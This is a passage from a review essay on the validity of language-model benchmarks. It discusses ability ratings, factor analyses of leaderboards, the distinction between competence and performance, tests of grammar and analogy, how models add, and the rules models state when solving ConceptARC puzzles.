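On familiar tasks, the ratings do no better than the fine-tuned model, although they take far less computing to use. Their advantage is on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, but even there they help less with some models. On new benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues think the main reasons are that their benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands and contain too few questions that are hard for the best models. The second problem has surely grown, because models have improved a lot since those tests.

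Zhou and colleagues report that six of the 18 demands predict about as well as the full set, so the results don't show that the demands correspond to 18 separate abilities. In a 2026 essay promoting the method, the ADeLe Team, named after the set of rated questions, compares its list with one from the OECD. It concludes that the initial choice of list matters little, as long as researchers build predictive models to find out which abilities are relevant. This helps with prediction, but if different lists predict about equally well, successful prediction can't show that models have the abilities on any particular list.

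The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to examine 14 benchmarks, comparing the list of demands that each benchmark's designers claimed to measure with the list that the ratings indicate. The two lists never shared more than 40% of the demands that appeared on either one, and for nine benchmarks they shared none. Those nine include the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, which suggests that the standard is strict. To meet it, a benchmark apparently needs questions at a range of levels for each demand it claims to measure. *Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings to choose small sets of questions that are cheaper to run than whole benchmarks.

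### Abilities extracted from leaderboards

Zhou and colleagues chose their list of abilities in advance. Other researchers try to discover the abilities from the scores of many models. They often use a latent factor model, in which each score is a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors plus an error specific to the benchmark:

score = (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + … + error

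The researchers estimate the factors and their weights, called loadings, from the correlations between benchmarks. They often name each factor after the benchmarks on which it has high loadings.

Such studies have disagreed about how many factors there are. The ADeLe Team cites one study that found three factors, another that found two, and a third that found a single general factor. It attributes the disagreement to narrow collections of benchmarks and the rapid turnover of models. If all the models in a generation have a capability, or none do, it causes no differences in their scores, so the analysis will miss it.

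In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2025 Oxford master's thesis posted in February 2026, Ryan Kearns gives another reason to distrust the factors. He argues that the largest factor is often a stand-in for model size, which is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the network. Psychologists know of no comparable design feature in people. As with the rankings that Desai and colleagues compared, differences in size make all the scores rise and fall together. Researchers usually enter only the scores, not the sizes, so the factor model fits best if one factor captures this shared pattern. In Burnell and colleagues' study of 29 models, the factor they labeled comprehension correlated .70 with the logarithm of model size.

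Kearns looked for the same effect in 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, using their scores on 19 multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance that the factors accounted for. Model size predicted about 47% of the variation in that factor. Size explained only part of the correlation between tasks, which averaged .64 before he controlled for size and .48 after.

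His alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size as an influence on every capability:

capability = (effect of size × logarithm of size) + remainder

The capabilities then determine the scores, again with an error for each task. A small model can have a higher capability than a larger one if its remainder is high enough. If a model struggles with the format of one task, that can count as error in that task's score instead of distorting the model's estimated capabilities. Kearns also transformed the scores so that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, rising from the guessing rate towards 100%.

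The new model had three main factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the variance that the factors accounted for. The first had its highest loadings on tasks such as counting objects and reading tables, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm and judging causes, and the third on keeping track of changing situations. The S-shaped curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, because Kearns got nearly the same factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, when he used the curve but left out size. Kearns instead concludes that including size had exposed the dominant factor as an illusion. Adding size improved two measures that weigh fit against complexity but made the other measures of fit slightly worse. The three factors still depend heavily on size, which predicts between 38% and 55% of the variation in each.

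Kearns then tested whether the capabilities could predict scores on a new task. He withheld one task at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld task to learn how those scores depended on the capabilities, then predicted the top 20%. He compared these predictions with those from model size alone and from a method by Ruan and colleagues, which summarizes the scores without allowing for errors specific to each task.

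| Method | Average squared error on withheld tasks |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Ruan and colleagues' method | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

Both methods that use the other scores beat size alone on all 19 tasks, which is good evidence that those scores contain useful information beyond size. The evidence that Kearns's method is better than Ruan's is weak. Kearns's method had the smaller error on 12 of the 19 tasks, and about 70% of its total advantage came from one task about the timing of events. Kearns reports that the difference isn't statistically significant (p = .64). His test ignores that both methods predicted the same tasks, but the difference isn't significant in a paired comparison of his published errors either (p is about .18). The withheld tasks came from the same benchmark as the others, so success on them provides little evidence of how well the capabilities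 would predict quite different kinds of test.

### Whether a demand assumes a process

The demand scales have names such as "logical reasoning" that sound like processes, and Burnell and colleagues likewise labeled one of their factors "reasoning". Kearns doesn't name his factors, and he acknowledges that his data can't show that capabilities cause the scores. Zhou and colleagues, however, use process language in the ratings themselves. Their rubric for logical reasoning covers applying rules or systematic steps to premises, and one of their rubrics for critical thinking covers monitoring and regulating thought processes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses the same ratings, describes them as requirements that "a fully competent solver must satisfy". Taken literally, this is false, because a system that had stored the answer to the question about A and E could give it without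 any logical reasoning. The rating describes how a competent person would probably work out the answer.

Zhou and colleagues also tied the levels to people, with a rule of thumb that about one person in ten should be able to answer a level-2 question, one in a hundred a level-3 question and one in a thousand a level-4 question. But they set the levels largely by judgment, and they suggested level 4 for a well-known test of mind modeling that most five-year-olds pass. In the test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test-taker has to realize that Sally will look in the basket.

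The ratings can still be useful for machines. If a model's success falls steadily as the rated level rises, the rating helps to predict its results even if the model works in a completely different way from people. A logical-reasoning ability of 4.3 then means that the model gets about half the questions right at that level, provided they don't demand any other ability at a higher level. This ability is an outcome-defined construct because the model can answer the questions by any means, although human ideas about process determine which questions belong in the range.

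Zhou and colleagues also say that their method can explain a failure causally, by showing that one of the model's abilities was too low for the question. But they calculated the ability from the model's successes and failures on similar questions, so saying that the model failed because its logical reasoning is weak may only mean that it usually fails questions like this one. For a causal explanation, they would need evidence of something in the model that produces the failures.

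Embretson's method of changing the items would be a good first step. A researcher could add premises to a logic question while keeping its vocabulary, length and subject as similar as possible, then check whether the model's success rate falls as much as its curve predicts. Like Paquin and Jain, Zhou and colleagues used existing questions, in which the demands tend to occur together. Their ratings for abstraction, for example, correlate above .8 with those for two other demands. A model that seems weak in logic may instead be weak in abstraction.

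The list may also omit things that are difficult only for machines. Many language models have miscounted the letters in ordinary words, partly because they process text in tokens rather than letter by letter. Adults find counting letters trivial, so a human rater would give the task low levels on every demand, and a model's failure would look like weakness in counting or attention. Researchers could add a scale for this problem now that they know about it, but they would have had no reason to include one beforehand if they were working from human psychology.

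## Whether competence requires human-like processes

Testers who take their list of abilities from human psychology can misjudge a machine in two ways. They may conclude that a model lacks an ability when it actually failed the item because of something people find trivial, such as counting letters. They may also refuse to count a success because the model used a method no person would use. Both problems depend on what counts as competence, and most writers start from the distinction between competence and performance that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965.

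### Competence and performance

Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about her language, from performance, what she does on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" even though she knows the past tense of "swim". Most people also get lost in "The cat that the dog that the boy fed chased ran away", although it follows the same rules as "The cat that the dog chased ran away". The usual explanation is that they run out of working memory. An English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the necessary knowledge.

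Psychologists use the distinction to compare minds that can't all take the same test. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed babies a puppet show, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests they did expect things to fall. A different test can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this may only be because their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made a lack of linguistic competence a much more likely explanation.

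### Firestone's rules for a fair comparison

Firestone, a psychologist, wants researchers to take the same care with machines, and proposes three rules. His cases mostly come from the image-recognition networks of the 2010s, so they are now more useful as examples of method than as evidence about current systems.

One rule for comparing machines with people is to give the machine human limits. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see could make a network label it as something completely different. Some researchers took this as a sign that networks and people process images very differently. But human eyes blur fine detail, while a network receives every pixel. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that would still fool them. The changes that made these networks call a cat a dog had to add features that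 looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the changed picture briefly also called it a dog.

Another rule is to test people under the machine's constraints. Networks confidently labeled some meaningless patterns as a "crossword puzzle" or an "armadillo", but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels, so they couldn't answer "black and white bars". When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from the network's label and others on the same list, people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. This result narrows the gap between people and networks, though agreement above chance can still be far from complete.

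The remaining rule is to adapt the task to each test-taker, as psychologists do when they reward children with stickers and adults with money. Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognize an airplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply when the patch gets slightly smaller, while the accuracy of networks declined gradually. However, Ullman's team had selected the patches for people. When Funke and colleagues used patches selected for the networks, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too. People and networks still relied on different parts of the picture, which Firestone considers a less important difference.

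In one of Firestone's cases, the difference between people and machines remains. Kim and colleagues (2018) trained nine networks to judge simple relations between shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. On one same-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. People's blurred vision can't explain this, since people did better, and neither can the labels, since both had the same two. Even ducklings can learn a similar task. Firestone concludes that networks of this design probably lacked the ability. The case is important for his argument because the distinction between performance and competence would be useless for comparisons if it could only be used to excuse failures.

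### Failures of grammar

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2026), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply the distinction to language models and describe two errors that come from judging models by human standards. Auxiliary oversight is assuming that a model that fails a test always lacks the competence, when something else may have caused the failure. Mechanistic chauvinism is dismissing a model's method as not really competent because it differs from the human one. To avoid attributing humanlike knowledge to a machine, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions.

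Grammar is a good subject for studying auxiliary oversight, because a tester can examine a model's grammar without asking it a question. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so the tester can take a minimal pair, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and check whether the grammatical sentence is more probable. The tester can also put both sentences in a prompt and ask which is better, but then the model also has to interpret the question and answer in the required form. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, and later researchers have argued about which one reveals a model's grammatical competence.

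The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. Dentella and colleagues (2023) asked several models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatical, and concluded that the models couldn't tell. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, made a minimal pair from each sentence and compared the probabilities the models assigned to its two versions. The models were at or near ceiling on everything except center embedding, in which one clause is nested in the middle of another. People scored 47.1% on those sentences, slightly below chance. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same prompt people had seen, two older models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

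Comparing the probabilities of two sentences shows which is grammatical only if the sentences are closely matched. A sentence's probability also depends on its length, words and topic, so "The archivist yodels" could easily be less probable than "The cat are hungry". In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) tested this with 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As their theory predicted, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were not paired. A model can therefore pass every minimal-pair test even if no probability threshold separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

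Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether extra task demands hurt weaker models more, as they do young children. They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using an easier and a harder method for each of four abilities. For grammar and for predicting the last word of a passage, the easier method was to measure the probabilities the model assigned, and the harder one was to prompt it for an answer. For two kinds of reasoning, the model chose between given answers in the easier version and produced its own in the harder one. In one reasoning item, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to work out the price of the coat. The right answer is $1.50, though $3 is tempting. In the easier version, the model only has to assign a higher probability to $1.50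 than to $3.

The gap between the two methods was smaller in larger models for three of the four abilities. The evidence is fairly strong for predicting words (p = .005) and completing patterns of digits (p = .009), but weak for grammar (p = .046). Problems like the coat showed no significant effect, and larger models preferred the tempting answer. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training, and its abilities showed up earlier with the easier method. All 13 models were base models, which had not been trained to answer questions, so some of the gap may come from models not attempting the task, as in Harding and Sharadin's example of the base model that continues a worksheet.

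In the newest results, prompting sometimes works better than comparing probabilities. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, studied which word a reply should emphasize. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. He wrote 282 such pairs, marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals and boldface, and tested 17 models from three recent families. Every model beat chance when he compared the probabilities it assigned to the two replies. As in the earlier studies, smaller models did worse when he asked them which reply was better. But some larger models, especially in Google's Gemma 4 family, did much better when asked.

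Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom write emphasized words unprompted, so both replies are improbable and the difference between them is noisy. When the replies are already in the prompt, the model only has to judge them. To test this, he marked the emphasized word with random symbols instead of capitals, a format a model would hardly ever write. Both methods became less accurate, but the probability method's accuracy fell by a larger proportion. He also ran the items without the question about Phil. Larger models did far better with the question but still scored slightly above chance without it, so the items contain some clues that don't depend on context.

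Neither method is therefore always the purer test of what a model knows about language. Pasternak compares probabilities to producing speech and prompted judgments to understanding it, and thinks both may be real parts of a model's ability. In practice, the choice depends on how the model will be used. A teacher who wants a model to correct her pupils' essays needs it to make explicit judgments, so failing at them would matter even if its probabilities were perfect.

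### Nested sentences

A second dispute is about whether models can handle one clause inside another. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the verb "are" must agree with "keys", and "holds" with "man". *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reported that an older type of network did worse than chance on the inner verb in long nested sentences, while people stayed above chance.

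Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, repeated the test on eight transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In the short version, "The keys that the man holds are", the English models made almost no errors on "holds", but adding three words could push their accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. This happened to the versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", where a singular noun stands between two plural ones. Scores this low suggest that the models were following a wrong rule, perhaps one that gave too much weight to the plural nouns. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models' grammar was brittle compared with people's.

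As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Andrew Lampinen (2023) objected that the comparison between people and models was unfair because the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentence. When Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any tested on people.

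A handful of example sentences is far too little to teach a system English agreement from scratch, so the models must have had most of what they needed already. The examples probably indicated what kind of text would follow. Lampinen's result is a good reason to reject the claim that transformers can't process such sentences, but it doesn't establish that they process them as people do, because different methods could produce the same accuracy. GPT-2 is now very old, so its errors are mainly of historical interest.

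### Analogies in an altered alphabet

The third dispute is harder to settle because the two sides disagree about which part of the task counts as the ability. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) found that language models matched or surpassed the average person on several kinds of new analogy problem, including letter strings. For example, if *a b c* changes to *a b d*, then *i j k* should change to *i j l*. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then changed the order of the alphabet. If the new alphabet begins *x l k w b f* and *x l k* changes to *x l w*, then *l k w* should change to *l k b*. The models did worse on such problems, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

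Webb and colleagues replied that the altered problems require a model to count positions in the new alphabet, which models of the time did badly unless they could run code. On this view, a model may identify that the last letter moves one step forward but fail to find the next letter. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible. They note that people also have to keep track of steps but can look back at the printed alphabet, so this hardly slows them down.

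Lewis and Mitchell's side can answer that a general ability for analogy should let a model apply a familiar relation in an unfamiliar setting. A model that succeeds only with the ordinary alphabet may be relying on having often seen *k* followed by *l*. A tester can check whether finding the next letter is the obstacle by asking the model which letter follows *k* in the new alphabet. If it usually answers correctly but still fails the analogies, finding the next letter isn't the problem. If it can't answer, the failed analogies are weak evidence about its ability to make analogies. The original results describe models from 2023 and 2024 and can't be used to predict how current models would do.

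### When a failure can be excused

Millière and Rathkopf also discuss obstacles inside the model, such as too little computation. They describe an experimental model that can process a sentence more or fewer times before answering. It had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because "the ___ were too big". After a few rounds of processing it preferred "jars", but after more rounds it preferred "glow sticks". Only the number of rounds changed, so the first answer didn't show that the model was unable to solve the problem. Many current models also do better on hard problems when they are allowed to write out more reasoning first.

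Another obstacle is that one method can interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. It first memorized the training examples and then developed a general method, but it kept making mistakes on new sums until further training removed the memorized answers. For a while, the network contained something like both the column adder and the table system from the first section.

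This reasoning could excuse any failure if testers may keep adding examples, tools and computing time until a model succeeds. Some of that help may supply the ability being tested instead of removing an obstacle to it. A calculator can remove a distraction from a test of whether a model understands word problems, but in a test of addition it does the adding. Millière and Rathkopf suggest treating a demand as auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role when it succeeds. This rule is clear in principle, but applying it requires knowing how the system succeeds, which researchers rarely know in detail. Without that knowledge, a tester can at least name the obstacle in advance, predict how much removing it will help, and check the prediction.

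### How language models add

Mechanistic chauvinism dismisses a model's successes when the model achieves them differently from people. On this view, a model that adds by a general method people don't use can't really add, however many sums it gets right. Researchers have found that models do add in ways quite unlike the method taught in school.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three medium-sized models adding numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a kind of spiral, which combines the number's overall size with its positions on several circles. One circle repeats every 10 numbers and another every 100. A dial with ten marks shows how circles can help with addition. On this dial, 36 points to 6 and 59 points to 9. Turning the hand by both amounts takes it one and a half times around to 5, the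 last digit of 95. On a dial with a hundred marks, the same procedure ends at 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models combine the two numbers in roughly this way. They altered the internal representations and observed the effect on the answers, which is the kind of evidence required under the causal theory of validity. They did not work out exactly how the models carry out the turning.

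*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two main paths at the same time. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other works out the last digit from what amounts to a small stored table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. Some of the same internal parts were also active in texts that contained no written sum, such as when the model had to predict the year a journal volume appeared. This suggests that the model had not simply stored the answer to 36 + 59.

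When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This is the schoolbook method, and the model had presumably learned the description from human texts. The mismatch between this description and what the model actually did is one reason not to treat a model's written explanation as a record of its process. It doesn't count against the model's ability to add. A good cyclist may also give a wrong account of how she keeps her balance.

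When a model gets two-digit sums right without carrying digits as a child does, *From Prompts to Constructs* would call this mechanistic substitution. Such a case refutes a claim that the model uses the child's method, but not a claim that it gets the sums right.

### Whether generality is still a process definition

In the preprint of their paper, Millière and Rathkopf argue that competence should depend on the "generality and flexibility of the system's computations" rather than on resemblance to people. A network that has learned a general algorithm for addition can be competent even if no person adds that way. A giant table of memorized sums isn't competent, because it doesn't work for new cases.

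Someone who cares only about results could accept that reason. But a table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 can't fail on a new case if the claim of competence covers only those sums. If Millière and Rathkopf would call this table competent, they are using an outcome definition, and the general method was only evidence about results. If they would not, the method is part of what they mean by competence.

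Their wording fits the second reading better, because generality is a property of the computations and not of the list of right answers. On that reading, their process definition requires a general method but not a human one, so a pocket calculator meets it. Their other definition, the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, sounds more like an outcome definition, so the two are not fully consistent. One could reconcile them by including an unlimited range of inputs in the ideal conditions, since every finite lookup table would then eventually fail.

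Generality also comes in degrees. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method uses a small lookup table for the last digits, much as people rely on memorized single-digit sums, and the criterion sets no limit on lookup. A method that works for all two-digit numbers but fails at ten digits is more general than a list of answers but less general than the column method. To apply the criterion, a tester would have to state the range of inputs, as an outcome definition also requires.

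Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human cognition must be the standard because people are the only undisputed example of a being that thinks in language, and because models learn from human texts. They agree that research has to begin with human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. Studying the mechanisms in models may lead researchers to revise the list of abilities, perhaps until it no longer resembles the human one. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) similarly questions the assumption that researchers should evaluate models on benchmarks originally meant for people.

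This reply is convincing for abilities like addition, where correctness can be defined without referring to people, but less convincing for words such as "anxiety", where nobody can say what success would be without referring to them.

### When the claim is about resembling people

Comparing a model with people isn't chauvinism when the claim about the model is explicitly a claim about human likeness. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" from "human-like". A system that solves mathematics problems as accurately as people, using entirely different methods, is human-level but not necessarily human-like. A less accurate system that makes the same mistakes as people and is unsure about the same questions may be more human-like.

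Ying and colleagues give two practical reasons to want human-like systems. People can work more easily with a partner that behaves as they expect, and researchers can use such systems to simulate people in studies. They add that for judgments about humor or morality, there may be no correct answer apart from what people think. They don't recommend human likeness for tasks such as proving theorems or predicting protein structures, where copying human mistakes could do harm.

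They mainly object that benchmarks for humanlike abilities often include no human data. They took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgment and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and recruited 117 people to answer them. On average, the answers agreed with the official ones only 69.7% of the time. Agreement was highest, at 88%, on a set of simple ethical questions. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, it was 45%, below the 50% expected by chance. One remark was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." People rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average, but the benchmark labels it unsupportive. A model that matched the official answers perfectly would answer quite differently from the people in this study.

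Ying and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers. If 60% of people find a joke funny and 40% don't, a model that always calls it funny agrees with the majority but doesn't reproduce the disagreement. They also suggest recording how strongly each person holds a view, because a group split between two confident camps differs from a group in which everyone is unsure.

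Even so, their definition doesn't require a human process. They define human likeness by patterns of judgment, error and uncertainty, and accept that a system might produce these through entirely non-human internal representations. In the terms of the first section, this is an outcome definition, where the outcome is a match with people. It suits a company that wants to know how customers will react to an advertisement, as long as the match has been shown for similar advertisements.

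For other purposes, the internal process must be human-like too. Firestone describes the hope that scientists could use networks as model organisms, for example by damaging part of a network to learn what similar damage would do to a brain. This works only if the damaged part does a similar job to some part of the brain. If the network reaches human-like answers through a different process, the experiment shows only how the network works. Calling a network a model organism in this sense therefore implies that its process is human-like, which matching answers cannot establish, however close the match.

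When AI systems are measured against people, the standard should be how people actually perform. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for the habit of defining mental abilities in human terms and then exaggerating how well humans do. Firestone explains that when we scoff at a machine's error, we may be comparing it with a skilled person in good conditions. Such comparisons overlook results like the human score of 47.1% on center embedding. A tester who assumed that people get full marks would have concluded that a model scoring 60% failed to match them, when it had done better.

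## What counts as evidence for one benchmark score under each definition

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles in the ConceptARC benchmark, and people solved 73%. From o3's score, readers may conclude that the model can solve puzzles like these, that it finds the abstract rule behind them, or that it reasons about them as people do. Each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

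Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, offers a way to work out what evidence each definition needs. He complained that the standard guidance covered how to collect each kind of evidence but not which kinds to collect, so testers were tempted to collect whatever was easiest. In his approach, the tester first writes down the interpretive argument, the chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from the score to the conclusion. She then builds a validity argument, the case for believing that chain, and concentrates on the assumptions that look most doubtful at the start.

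For the claim that o3 can solve such puzzles, the most doubtful assumption is probably that these puzzles fairly represent the rest. They have been public since 2023, so o3 may have seen some of them in training. A tester can check this assumption by writing new puzzles. For the claim that o3 finds the abstract rule, the doubtful assumption is that its right answers came from that rule. New puzzles test this less well, because a cue that works on the old puzzles may work on the new ones too. The claim that o3 reasons as people do also depends on how people solve the puzzles, which nobody can learn by testing o3.

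### Right answers and the rules behind them

ConceptARC uses the same kind of colored grids as Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. It covers 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, with ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task. Beger and colleagues gave the 480 test grids to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, sometimes as pictures and sometimes as text in which a digit stands for each color. They asked each model for the finished grid and for the rule in words. For comparison, they used unpublished data from an earlier study in which people saw the puzzles as pictures and also wrote down their rules.

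The researchers then classified the rules by hand. They called a rule intended if it used the concept the designers had in mind, unintended if it fitted the worked examples in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. In one puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row. One person's rule was to select the color in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the rarest digits, sort them and return the second smallest. Claude's rule fits all the examples and happened to give the right answer, but it doesn't use the color's position in the row.

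The table shows results for the text version, with a medium amount of reasoning and access to Python. The last four columns break down only the correct answers.

| | Right answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
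| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% of people's. Excluding unclear rules from the total raises the human figure to 9%.

Under an outcome definition, o3's score stays at 75.6% whatever its rules were, but the test conditions still matter a great deal. With pictures instead of digits, o3 solved only 29.2% of tasks. Without Python, Claude's score rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if one accepts correct grids in the wrong format. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives human accuracy on ConceptARC as 91%, against 25% for GPT-4. The human figure is probably so much higher than the later 73% because the 73% counts only first attempts.

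Under a process definition that requires the intended rule, o3's score falls to 55%, the share of all grids on which it gave both the right answer and the intended rule. The human score falls to between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclear rules were intended ones. A tester may also want to give credit for finding the rule but making a mistake in applying it. Claude stated the intended rule in 30% of its wrong answers. If those count, Claude and o3 both found the intended rule on about 57% of the grids, even though o3's accuracy was 20 percentage points higher. The two models were also level on this measure when the researchers ran 48 of the grids three times without Python. Someone choosing between them would therefore have reason to prefer o3 for its results, but not for its grasp of the concepts.

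When the models were given the grids as pictures, accuracy understated how often they worked out the intended rule. o3 stated the rule on 40% of the grids but solved 29.2%, and Gemini stated it on 23.5% but solved 5.8%. Many errors came from misjudging the grid's size or an object's position. These are auxiliary failures in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, at least if the claim is about abstraction rather than vision.

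The rules are useful even to someone who cares only about results. The published percentages imply that o3 got the test grid right 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule, but only 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. The corresponding figures are 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. An unintended rule fits the worked examples by definition, but it often fails on the next grid. Part of the gap may arise because difficult puzzles lead to both unintended rules and wrong answers. Even so, reading o3's rule would help a tester predict how it would do on further grids of the same task.

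### Unintended rules are not all shortcuts

The unintended category mixes rules that have little in common. In a task about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by choosing the color that filled the smallest share of the area it spanned. This works when the shapes on top hide much of the bottom one, but it would fail if the bottom shape were solid and mostly uncovered and a shape above it were full of holes. This shortcut would count against Claude under any process definition that requires a general method.

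In a task about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touches a black area that reaches the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues class this rule as unintended because it replaces containment with connections between neighboring cells. But being connected to the edge is a good definition of being outside, and a programmer might well choose it. The rule would miss the inner cells of large magenta objects because those cells touch no black. With a small repair, it would be an unusual but general method, like the pocket calculator's way of adding.

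The share of unintended rules therefore overstates how often the models used shortcuts if the claim is about general methods. It is more accurate for a claim about human likeness, since few people would describe the inside of a box by tracing paths to the edge. Beger and colleagues say that unintended rules are not incorrect but reflect a mismatch with humanlike abstraction.

The comparison with people is weaker, though, because people saw colors and so couldn't have sorted them by digit. Nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they had to work from rows of numbers. Beger and colleagues concede this, but reply that they are arguing against inferring humanlike abstraction from high accuracy. Their data are enough for that argument, but are weaker evidence that models and people would still differ if both had the same input.

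### How the claim changes what a finding means

If a model scores 90% on GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school word problems from the first section, someone may claim that it solves such problems, that it solves them by reasoning through the steps with some general method, or that it solves them as schoolchildren do. The table shows which of five findings would undermine each claim.

| Finding | Claim about results | Claim about reasoning | Claim about human likeness |
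|---|---|---|---|
| The model saw some of the problems in training | Yes, if the claim covers new problems | Yes, for any problems it answered from memory | Yes, unless the children had seen them too |
| It relies on a surface cue, such as adding whenever a problem contains "in total" | Yes, if the range includes problems where the cue misleads | Yes | Only if children don't rely on the same cue |
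| It used a calculator | No, if the definition allows one | No for choosing the right sums, yes for working them out | Yes, unless the children had one |
| It gave a false explanation of its method | No, unless the user needs the explanation | Not by itself, but the explanation no longer supports the claim | Not by itself, since people also misdescribe their methods |
| It used an unusual but general method | No | No | Yes if the claim is about the method, no if it is only about matching answers and errors |

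Leaked problems come closest to damaging every claim, although someone who cares only about results objects to them only as a sampling failure.

GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator, and Bean and colleagues propose building one into the benchmark. The model would write an expression such as 12 × 7 + 5 and the scoring program would evaluate it, so scores wouldn't depend on whether testers had supplied a calculator. Bean and colleagues also point out that the creators attribute the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a low score could come from misreading the problem. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, although models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. They find less support for interpreting scores as a measure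 of logical reasoning. In Kane's terms, that interpretive argument has an extra step that nobody has supported.

### Changing the items and studying the errors

A tester who can't inspect a model's internals can still test a claim about its process by changing the items. If a feature shouldn't matter to that process, changing it shouldn't change the answers. The digits in ConceptARC are such a feature, since a 3 could stand for green or any other color. Beger and colleagues had seen many rules that used the order of the digits, so they replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and & and gave the puzzles of two related benchmarks to GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model. Averaged over two runs, its accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1, the current name of Chollet's corpus, and from 23% to 15% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

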